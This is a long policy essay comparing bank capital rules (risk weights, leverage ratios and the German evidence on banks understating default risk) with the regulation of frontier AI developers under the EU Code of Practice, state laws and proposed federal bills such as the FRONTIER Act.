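A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 40%, so its risk-weighted assets are 40. It needs 4 of capital to meet a 10% risk-weighted requirement and 5 to meet a 5% leverage requirement. If the Fed's stress test projects losses of 3 and the bank must have capital of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets left afterward, it needs 3 + 0.045 × 40 = 4.8. The bank must meet the highest of the three requirements, which is 5. This example treats the stress test as a separate requirement to keep the arithmetic simple, but the Fed actually turns the result into a buffer on top of the risk-weighted requirement.

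| Average risk weight | Risk-weighted requirement | Stress test | Leverage requirement | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5.7 | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | 4 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 4.35 | 5 | 5 |

Now suppose the bank revises its risk models and the average weight falls from 40% to 30%, though its loans haven't changed. The risk-weighted requirement falls to 3. The stress test requirement falls by less, because the Fed projects the losses itself. The leverage requirement is still 5, so the bank gains nothing. A bank that started at 60% could save at most 1 by revising its models, however low it pushed the weights.

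### What German banks did with their own risk models

Banks do lower their risk weights. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied loan records from Germany's central bank after 2007, when the country adopted the international Basel II agreement. Basel II let banks calculate risk weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Smaller banks mostly kept the older, standard weights.

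The large banks couldn't switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the model for each group of loans. Some firms therefore had loans from two banks that were both estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year. The estimate determined how much capital the loan required at one bank but had no effect on capital at the other, which was still waiting for approval.

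For the same firm in the same year, banks reported default risks 22 to 29% lower where the estimate affected their capital, though the estimates should have been about the same on average. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Actual losses on those loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%. In an earlier version of the study, they put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

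Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach, so the banks don't seem to have simply altered their old figures. But in 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual defaults by about a percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The understatement was also greater at banks short of capital, and under a version of the rules that left more to the bank's judgment.

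They consider deliberate "optimisation" the most natural explanation but accept that there are others. They also didn't weigh the harm against possible benefits, such as more lending.

These banks' compliance work included building expensive risk management systems that the regulator had to certify, and many had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. The work lowered the measured risk of the loans without making them safer. This is arguably worse than crowding out, because the work itself reduced the banks' protection against losses. It also favoured the banks that could afford it. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard weights. In a policy brief, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

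### One simple rule or several

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, had made a similar case in a speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). The speech starts from the fact that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. Haldane argued that complex rules require too much information, predict badly when there is little past data to learn from, and may encourage defensive behaviour. According to the Bank of England (2012), his tests found that simple measures, such as the leverage ratio, predicted bank failures better than risk-weighted measures or models that combined many indicators.

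American regulators let qualifying small banks follow a rule of this kind. Bowman described in *Supervision and regulation* (June 2026) how more of them can now meet a single leverage ratio of 8% instead of the risk-weighted rules. This is higher than the leverage requirements for large banks, which makes sense if no risk-weighted rule requires more capital from a small bank that fills its balance sheet with risky loans.

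Researchers at the Bank of England later tested whether several measures identify failing banks better than one. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) used the capital and liquidity ratios of a sample of global banks in 2005 and 2006. Liquidity ratios show whether a bank has enough cash, or assets it can quickly sell, to survive a run. They set a threshold for each ratio and checked which thresholds, alone or combined, would have identified the banks that later failed. The results generally favoured a small set of different measures.

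The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because both favour simple measures over elaborate models. Sujit Kapadia, one of the later study's researchers, is also among the people Haldane and Madouros thanked for help with the speech. Buckmann and colleagues add that a few simple measures can be better than one.

Neither study settles whether several measures are harder to game than one. Regulators had mostly judged banks on the risk-weighted ratio, so banks had the most reason to manipulate it. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because fewer banks were trying to improve it.

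The better argument is that gaming one ratio doesn't help with the other. Understating risk lowers a bank's risk-weighted requirement but not its leverage requirement. Buying riskier assets can earn the bank more without raising its leverage requirement, but it raises the risk-weighted one. To get around both, a bank has to take more risk and hide it. Even then, the leverage ratio limits the shortfall in capital. If accurate risk weights would require 7 units of capital and the bank's models produce a requirement of 3, a leverage requirement of 5 leaves the bank 2 units short instead of 4.

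### How several requirements distort lending

Several requirements can also change what banks do in ways that nobody intended. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*, argue that regulators should merge them into one wherever possible. Otherwise, different requirements bind at different banks, and the same activity needs more capital at one bank than at another. With the percentages from the example above, the extra capital needed is:

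| New assets | Bank limited by the risk-weighted ratio | Bank limited by the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of government bonds | 0 | 5 |
| 100 of business loans | 10 | 5 |

Bonds are cheaper to hold at the first bank and business loans at the second, regardless of which bank is better at judging borrowers. The second bank, which is limited by its leverage ratio, also has a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones. With an average risk weight of 40%, and ignoring the stress test, it could sell 10 of bonds and buy 10 of business loans without needing more capital.

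There is some evidence that such interactions affect lending. In a study of 54 French banks since 2014, Clerc, Lecarpentier and Pouvelle (2025) found that four pairs of requirements, most involving the leverage ratio, interacted in ways that significantly affected lending growth. We can't tell from this whether the banks became safer or less safe.

Brookings' *Simplify but don't dilute bank capital standards* explains that Greenwood and colleagues counted at least ten capital requirements for the largest American banks and proposed simplifying them without lowering the total amount of capital required. They would deal with gaming by giving regulators more freedom to respond, for example by designing a stress test around a trick that banks had started to use. In an article for Banking Perspectives' *The Future of Payments* (2018), they acknowledged that the limits of discretion were perhaps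 the most important caveat. Regulators could also use that freedom to be more lenient, as state bank examiners often were.

### What American regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the three federal banking agencies lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks so that it would be a backstop that seldom binds. Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, supported the change because he thought a leverage ratio that binds in ordinary times encourages banks to take more risk, but he wanted the change to go further (Miran 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*). Since April 2026, the requirement for banks owned by the largest groups has been at most 4%, down from 6%.

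Michael Barr, another governor, voted against it. His *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025) put the reduction in required capital at $219 billion, or 28%, for the banks themselves, but only $13 billion for their parent companies. The agencies stressed that restrictions on the parents would generally stop the banks' capital from reaching shareholders (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards*, 2025). Barr replied that the parents' figure was small only because the risk-weighted rules still applied to them. Without those rules, it would have been about $209 billion.

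Four months later, the agencies proposed to lower the risk-weighted requirements too, expecting a modest decrease in overall capital. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, calculated that these proposals, together with the leverage and stress test changes, would cut the largest banks' requirements by 6%, or $60 billion. One weakness of relying on overlap is that each rule looks safe to relax while the others are in place, and regulators can then relax those too.

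The proposals would also stop requiring the largest banks to calculate their risk-weighted ratios twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the duplication "creates burden without providing corresponding benefits" (Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*). Barr thought that banks could easily keep doing the simpler calculation and that two ways of assessing risk were worth having. Neither said how many hours the second calculation takes. The German evidence partly supports Bowman, because the new single approach would replace the calculation based on banks' own models of credit risk (Federal Reserve (2026), *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*).

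Banks would still use their own models for trading risks, but the American proposal changes how regulators combine a model's result with that of a standard calculation. The international standard sets a floor based on the standard calculation, which limits how far a bank can use its model to reduce its requirement. The American proposal drops the floor and makes the standard result a cap, so the bank can always use the lower of the two results. Suppose the standard calculation gives 5 and the floor is 70% of that, or 3.5. If the bank's model gives 3, the international rule requires 3.5 and the American one 3. If the model gives 6, the international rule requires 6 and the American one 5.

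Some of the overlap was probably duplication. Bowman pointed out that the stress test and the risk-weighted rules can both require capital for the same trading losses. The agencies planned to raise one requirement and lower the other, and Bowman expected the total to stay about the same. But Barr calculated that the changes for trading risks would reduce the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. Removing a duplicate requirement can therefore be reasonable in principle and still leave banks with less capital to absorb losses.

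In September 2026 the Fed also voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). This makes the Fed more accountable, but a bank that knows the models in advance can choose assets that do well in them. The change also leaves the Fed less room to surprise banks, which Greenwood and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to do. The risk-weighted changes are not yet final, but Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed should vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

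### Why copies of one document add little

The leverage ratio protects against bad risk models because it doesn't use them. If three regulators instead applied the 10% risk-weighted requirement to the bank's own figure of 30, each would require 3, so the highest requirement would still be 3.

California, New York and Illinois are in much the same position when they rely on one developer's safety framework and model reports. If the developer has underestimated what its model can do, all three states get the same underestimate and have no independent figure to compare it with.

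The closest equivalent to a stress test would be an evaluation that outsiders design and run. The European Commission's power to demand access to models makes this possible. An equivalent of the leverage ratio would be a safeguard that applies however dangerous the developer judges a model to be, such as a fixed level of protection for the weights of every model above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's Code comes close by requiring protection against insiders and non-state thieves. The state laws use compute to decide which developers are covered but let them choose their own safeguards.

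A fixed safeguard would share the leverage ratio's faults. It would be as burdensome for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and would give developers a reason to train models just below the threshold. It would work best as a minimum that careful developers already exceed.

German supervisors approved each model only once they were comfortable with its reliability, yet the approved models still understated the risk. Illinois's auditors could also miss risks, since they will check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is an easier test to pass.

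Researchers could discover the problem in Germany because enough firms default each year to test the predictions. Nobody can test predictions about AI catastrophes that way. But researchers could still compare two estimates of the same thing, as they did in Germany, using a developer's score for a dangerous ability and an outside laboratory's score for the same model. If the developer's scores were lower mainly near the point where expensive safeguards become necessary, that would suggest it was doing what the German banks did. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic, although he didn't think it had led the company to make unreasonable judgments.

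## The Brussels effect: from data protection to AI

A strict rule can change what companies do in places where it has no legal force. If a developer tests a model because the EU requires it, users in Brazil get a tested model too. One strict authority could then raise the minimum standard for everyone. Researchers have measured how far this happened with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, and the results are less encouraging than the theory.

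### Five conditions for a worldwide standard

The political scientist David Vogel described the pattern in the 1990s, and it became known as the California effect. California had strict emission limits for cars, and its market was too large for carmakers to give up. Later writers often attribute the effect to production costs, since building every car to the strict standard can be cheaper than building two kinds. But Frankenreiter points out in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* that Vogel's own account was more political. In that account, companies that already had to meet a strict rule lobbied for similar rules elsewhere.

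Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), sets out five conditions:

- **A large market.** EU rules on recycling old cars influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
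- **A preference for strict rules.** If another government is stricter, companies will follow that one instead.
- **Targets that can't move.** A tax on financial trades could drive the trading abroad, but consumers rarely emigrate to avoid a safety rule.
- **Non-divisibility.** It must be illegal, technically impossible or too expensive for a company to keep different standards in different markets.

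Without non-divisibility, companies comply in Europe and do as they like elsewhere.

Bradford describes a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply an EU rule worldwide although no other government requires it, and a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rule into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that has already paid to meet the EU standard has a reason to want its competitors at home to meet it too.

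Two governments may also be strict about different things. Bradford argues that a company that can't separate its markets may then end up with a higher standard than either government required. If Europe limited the lead in a toy and America limited its small parts, a single toy for both markets would have to meet both limits. Overlapping rulebooks could raise the minimum standard for AI in the same way, provided that developers can't apply each rulebook's requirements only in its own market.

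### Which companies took the GDPR worldwide

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, including Americans whom the GDPR didn't protect. Many observers took this as proof of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same, using weekly copies of the privacy policies of 696 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 policies that American and other non-EU services showed to American users, and 339 policies for users in Germany and the UK.

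Most companies did not follow Google and Facebook. Between April and July 2018, 37% of the policies for Americans gained no new text, including Amazon's. Only 18% changed as much as Google's and Facebook's, compared with 43% of the policies for Europeans. The average policy grew by 16.5% for Americans and 65% for Europeans.

The European websites might have been different kinds of businesses, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that appeared in both groups. Their European policies gained 11 percentage points more new text on average than their American ones. Frankenreiter concluded that most American services gave Europeans more protection than they gave Americans, and that only a small minority complied with the GDPR worldwide.

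A 2019 student thesis by Jeremy Colvin at Princeton is more favourable to the Brussels effect. It found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) cite this in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* as evidence of a strong de facto effect. Both findings can be true, because a website can offer these two rights without granting the others. Frankenreiter's test is closer to Bradford's theory, which is about companies adopting the whole standard.

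Facebook extended its new privacy policy to everyone in 2018, but when its messaging service WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, some of the most criticised changes applied only outside Europe. Microsoft also spread the GDPR by requiring all its suppliers to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how multinational clients pressed Australian firms with no European customers to make their software compliant.

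These results don't fit the cost argument well. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to find it unusually hard to apply different data protection standards in different jurisdictions, because companies collect and organise data at the start of production. Most companies in Frankenreiter's sample did so anyway. Those that didn't may have had reasons other than cost, such as wanting a good reputation or thinking customers would value the protection.

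### What changed besides the privacy policies

A privacy policy states what a company promises to do with data, which is weak evidence of what it actually does. Some researchers have therefore examined companies' websites directly.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. It counted how often each site connected visitors to outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, which can use the connection to track people. Websites cut these connections after the GDPR took effect, including those with mainly non-European audiences. This is better evidence of a worldwide effect than the privacy policies provide. But Google's market share grew, so some of the change moved data towards one large company.

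The reduction may not have lasted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 popular websites and found that their use of such vendors for European visitors fell by 15% just after the law took effect. Use was back to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Slow enforcement in those years may be part of the reason.

Consent notices were the most visible change and perhaps the least useful. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the notices on 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website could therefore buy a compliance product, show it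 to every visitor and keep collecting nearly as much data as before.

### Two accounts of what privacy teams did

Research on the people responsible for privacy inside companies gives both of the outcomes that supporters and critics of AI rulebooks expect.

Bamberger and Mulligan (2015) interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground*. They found real change where the law set broad duties and the officers had enough authority to interpret them. The Federal Trade Commission punishes unfair and deceptive business practices, so American officers couldn't satisfy it by completing a fixed list. They had to think about what customers would expect and what might cause a scandal, which gave them a reason to take part in designing products. German officers were similarly influential. In France and Spain, where more of the work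 was meeting the regulator's specific requirements, officers had less influence over business decisions.

Waldman's interviews with engineers, designers and lawyers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) suggested that the privacy officers' ambitions had barely reached the people who built the products. Many engineers thought of privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or encrypting data, and considered it only late in the design, if at all. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that companies were creating symbols of compliance, such as policies, training sessions, impact assessments and audits, and that regulators and courts were accepting these as proof that companies protected privacy.

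Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a reputation for leadership, who could describe their own influence accurately without knowing how little of it reached junior programmers. Waldman's interviews would have missed products that a privacy officer had stopped before engineers started work. The rules also differed. An open-ended duty is hard to satisfy with a form, but over time companies and consultants turn it into a standard procedure that a form can satisfy. Neither body of work measures how often each outcome occurs.

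The comparison suggests checking whether the person responsible for compliance at an AI developer can change a launch. The EU's Code of Practice is meant to give compliance staff that power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. This structure, along with the Code's requirement that these people have enough resources, resembles the arrangement that Bamberger and Mulligan found effective. But the guidance turns the duty to assign responsibilities into a detailed checklist. That will help a company that doesn't know where to start, but it will also make it easier to comply only on paper, as Waldman would expect.

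### The 2022 predictions for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung published their predictions in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and it was unclear whether it would cover general-purpose models. If it did cover them, they expected a de facto Brussels effect for some of these models. They thought much would depend on "early forking", which means having to split a product into two versions early in development.

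To follow a European rule about training data only in Europe, a company would have to fork its product early, training one model for Europe and another for everyone else. It could follow a rule that chatbots must identify themselves by adding a line of text for European users late in development. Tesla also forked its product late when it used a software update to limit its driver assistance system only in Europe.

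| Prediction in 2022 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some general-purpose models would follow EU rules worldwide | The AI Act covers them and most leading Western developers signed the Code, but there is little public evidence of worldwide changes |
| EU rules might spread to American states, notably California | Three states have frontier laws with some similar duties, but the EU's influence is unclear |
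| Companies facing state laws would push for federal ones | Anthropic and others have called for federal rules |
| Congress was unlikely to copy the EU | Congress has passed no frontier AI law |
| American rules were unlikely to be stricter than the EU's | Mostly correct, though Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit |

The predictions about governments have been fairly accurate. But a law can resemble the EU's without copying it because, as Siegmann and Anderljung themselves warned, two governments may be responding to the same problem. California's law grew out of the state's own failed 2024 bill, and New York and Illinois then copied most of the law's wording, so the de jure California effect is easier to see in frontier AI than the Brussels effect.

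The call for federal rules also fits Vogel's older account. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, the company said the law would create "a level playing field" but that it would prefer the federal government to handle frontier safety. A company that already publishes its safety tests loses little if its competitors have to do the same.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. According to TechInformed, Meta said the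 Code set Europe "down the wrong path", and xAI criticised its "overreach". TechInformed also reported that no Chinese company signed.

Companies had practical reasons to sign the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature therefore doesn't show that a company agreed with the Code or had to change anything to follow it.

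The partial signature from xAI is more informative because it shows a developer choosing between chapters. xAI signed the safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models and might look like the most demanding. It could have refused that chapter too if it had expected compliance to be very expensive. It may have thought that its existing practices were close enough, or that regulators would accept a generous description of them. The copyright chapter threatened access to training material, which every developer needs.

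Meta is still subject to the AI Act. According to METR's guide to the frontier laws, the Act covers any developer above the computing threshold whose model is or will be available in the EU, so Meta could avoid it only by keeping its most advanced models out of the EU.

Companies sometimes withhold models from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a model there that could handle images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models' image features directly. Both decisions came before the Code, and data protection law probably influenced them more than rules on catastrophic risk did. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of launches that the AI Act has delayed. But Llama 4 shows that a company can train one model for the whole world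 and still use a licence clause to limit its release by region.

### One trained model in many markets

A frontier model sold worldwide meets most of Bradford's conditions. Few developers would want to give up European customers, and the EU's rules are stricter than the American ones on most subjects. A developer can't escape them by training its model in Texas, because the law applies when the model goes on sale in Europe. But a developer can easily keep a model out of Europe if the model stays inside the company.

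The GDPR's weak point was regulatory capacity. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handled many of the most important cases. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a civil liberties group's 2021 finding that 98% of the major cases referred to that regulator were unresolved. For general-purpose AI, the Commission's own AI Office enforces the rules. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about severe risks. The office started quickly, but judging whether a model is safe is much harder than sending questions.

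The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* warns that the EU could lose its influence if lawmakers become so confident in the Brussels effect that they neglect the quality of their rules.

Non-divisibility depends on the particular duty. A company that already complies in Europe will save money by applying the same rule elsewhere if

V < D

where V is the extra cost of complying outside Europe, including any lost sales, and D is the cost of keeping a separate version. The following figures are invented:

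| EU duty | V | D | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model once for help with biological weapons | $0 | $1 million to keep separate records | Worldwide |
| Leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data | $10 million in lost sales to scientists | $500 million to train a second model | Worldwide |
| Run a filter on every request | $30 million in computing | $1 million to check where users are | Europe only |

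Testing is hard to limit to one market because developers use the same weights in all of them. If a test shows that the model can help someone make a nerve agent, the copy running in Canada can too, so leaving Canada out of the test saves no money. Protecting the weights is similar. A thief needs only one copy, so guarding a European data centre does little if the one in Virginia is exposed.

The response to a test is much easier to split by region. The developer could switch on a filter for European users only, or release the model in America while it finishes its European safeguards. The Code requires a report to the AI Office before the model goes on sale in the EU, so a developer could sell it elsewhere first and complete the report later. Testing can become regional too. If the developer tests the European version with all its filters running, the results would show little about a version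 that runs without them in other countries.

Companies may still prefer to keep one set of safeguards. Siegmann and Anderljung note that customers and employees criticise companies that offer foreigners a less safe product, and that technology workers have often protested against their employers' decisions. If someone used an unfiltered American version in an attack, the company would also find it hard to explain to a court why it had run the filter only in Europe. But some developers care less than others about reputation and liability.

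Filings are the easiest duty to handle separately for each jurisdiction. Reporting to the AI Office doesn't oblige a developer to write a report for Japan, and having to report an incident to New York within 72 hours doesn't shorten the deadline for reporting it to California. A developer under several rulebooks can therefore run one test for all of them, but the work of mapping that test to each rulebook's requirements can still grow with every authority that requires its own form.

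Separate rulebooks can also reinforce one another. California requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their safety frameworks. If the EU prompts a developer to add a cyberattack test to a framework it uses for both authorities, as OpenAI does, Californians should be able to read about the results. The results of tests for harmful manipulation might not be published, because it isn't on California's list of risks.

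No developer seems to have said publicly that it introduced a test for dangerous abilities because of the Code and then used the results to decide on releases outside Europe. Such a statement would be the clearest sign of a Brussels effect in frontier AI. The argument from costs gives good reason to expect such an effect, but a similar argument gave reason to expect that companies would apply the GDPR worldwide, and most didn't.

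### Whether the laws copied the developers

Developers' practices may resemble the laws because lawmakers copied what developers were already doing. Anthropic's first safety policy and the Seoul commitments came more than a year before the Code and SB 53. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches.

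This explanation accounts for much of the evidence, including how readily most developers signed the Code and why so much of their compliance text describes older work. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. A company could write such an account without changing any of the work it describes. For the leading developers, copying by lawmakers is probably the main reason that frameworks and model reports look alike.

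The Code drew on more than the developers' own policies. The Commission's guidance traces the Code's rules on risk responsibilities to good practice in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI returned harmful manipulation to its list of risks only after the Code required it, although little testing seems to have followed.

A law modeled on the best companies' practices can still raise standards at the others. A researcher who looked only at developers that already did what the law requires, such as Anthropic, would conclude that it had produced nothing but paperwork. The effect should be easier to find at developers like xAI, which started further behind.

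A copied law can also stop careful companies from getting worse, as Anthropic argued when it endorsed SB 53, though only in the practices it covers. Comparing a developer's practices before and after the law won't show this benefit, because they will look the same.

Pressure from outside these laws makes the causes even harder to separate. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 30, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment with President Trump on independent audits and strong internal controls. Meta had refused to sign the Code. If Meta hires an independent safety auditor next year, it could be keeping its promise to the White House, preparing for the Illinois audits or answering the AI Office's questions. Outsiders won't be able to tell which unless the company gives its reasons.

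## Ways to cut the duplicated work

A shared list like the banks' helps a company answer several regulators, but it doesn't reduce what those regulators require. Governments can reduce it by accepting compliance with one rulebook in place of another, replacing several rulebooks with one, or collecting reports through a single portal. AI may also make the remaining paperwork less work.

### Equivalence clauses in the state laws

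An equivalence clause lets compliance with one rulebook count as compliance with another. California, New York and Illinois each put one in their frontier AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how they work. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that standard, and a breach of the federal standard counts as a breach of state law.

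The clauses differ in the duties they cover:

| State duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Safety framework | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Covered |

No federal standard seems to have qualified yet. In September 2026 Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step and named no approved standard. There are few candidates, because Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

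Even with an approved standard, the clauses would save little work on incident reports. In the hypothetical theft of model weights, one federal report could replace the four that the developer sent to authorities in three states. But those four were nearly identical, so the developer would save perhaps an hour or two of copying and checking. Illinois's clause could save much more work, because one federal audit could replace a separate state audit.

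Each state also decides for itself which federal rules are equivalent to its own. Suppose a federal rule required incident reports within ten days, which is stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. If California accepted the federal rule and the other two states refused, the developer would still have the same number of rulebooks to follow, because the federal one would only replace California's.

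The main safety drawback is that a state may stop receiving incident reports. Under SB 53, a federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require anyone to report to California. The state could avoid this by accepting only federal rules under which its emergency office gets a copy of each report.

None of the three laws provides for mutual recognition, in which one state would accept a report made to another, and none accepts compliance with the EU's Code of Practice. Mutual recognition between the states would be easy to write, since their definitions match. But it would let a developer choose which state to answer to, and that choice could matter even under matching rules, because state and federal bank examiners reached different verdicts while applying the same ones. Sending a single form to all three states would save nearly as much work, and each state would still read the report.

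### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

Replacing the state laws with one federal law would remove more duplication. The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Trahan's office described it as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois laws in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could still enforce the national rules and receive the non-public information that developers submit.

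This arrangement, which Trahan's office called "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", would keep much of the benefit of having several supervisors. The developer would write one framework and one set of reports, but a lenient federal official couldn't stop a stricter state from suing.

In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the strictest state rule on each duty with the bill as described that month in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

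| Duty | Strictest state rule | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Change in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ten topics, with thresholds the developer chooses | Similar topics, plus federal minimum requirements | Higher, once the requirements exist |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Higher |
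| Stolen weights | Report only if someone dies or is injured | Report the theft itself | Higher |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | Not given in the summary | Unclear |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and an anonymous channel | No section on them | Lower, if the state protections fall |
| Largest ordinary fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | Higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce | Higher |

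As written, the bill would raise the minimum standard for most duties. In the hypothetical theft, federal officials would have learned of the stolen weights before the thieves attacked the hospital. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

The bill would also change which companies have the heavier duties. The states apply them to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, while the bill would apply them to companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could be covered for the first time, but a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $900 million on AI development would lose duties it has under state law.

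The continuous assessments are the most ambitious part. Developers that have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois's auditors won't do. However, safeguards would count as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that standard to justify a lot of risk. The assessors would also need the testers' time, as bank examiners do.

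If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so this process could limit the government as well as the developer.

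Whistleblowers would probably be worse off. The June draft protected employees from retaliation only if they reported violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California also protects people who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it doesn't list whistleblower protections, so California's might survive. They would be less useful if the rest of SB 53 no longer applied.

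The bill has not become law, and its contents are still changing. Trahan released an updated summary on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Other federal proposals

OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2, 2026. Its "reverse federalism" would copy the three state laws into federal law and then override the states. The blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed provision by provision, would also require an evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before each release. But the center couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

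This is still more than any state requires on paper, but how well it worked in practice would depend on how many evaluators the center could hire. If a developer released three models in a month and the center had staff to test only one, the other two would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Illinois's audits don't have this weakness because the developer has to pay for them.

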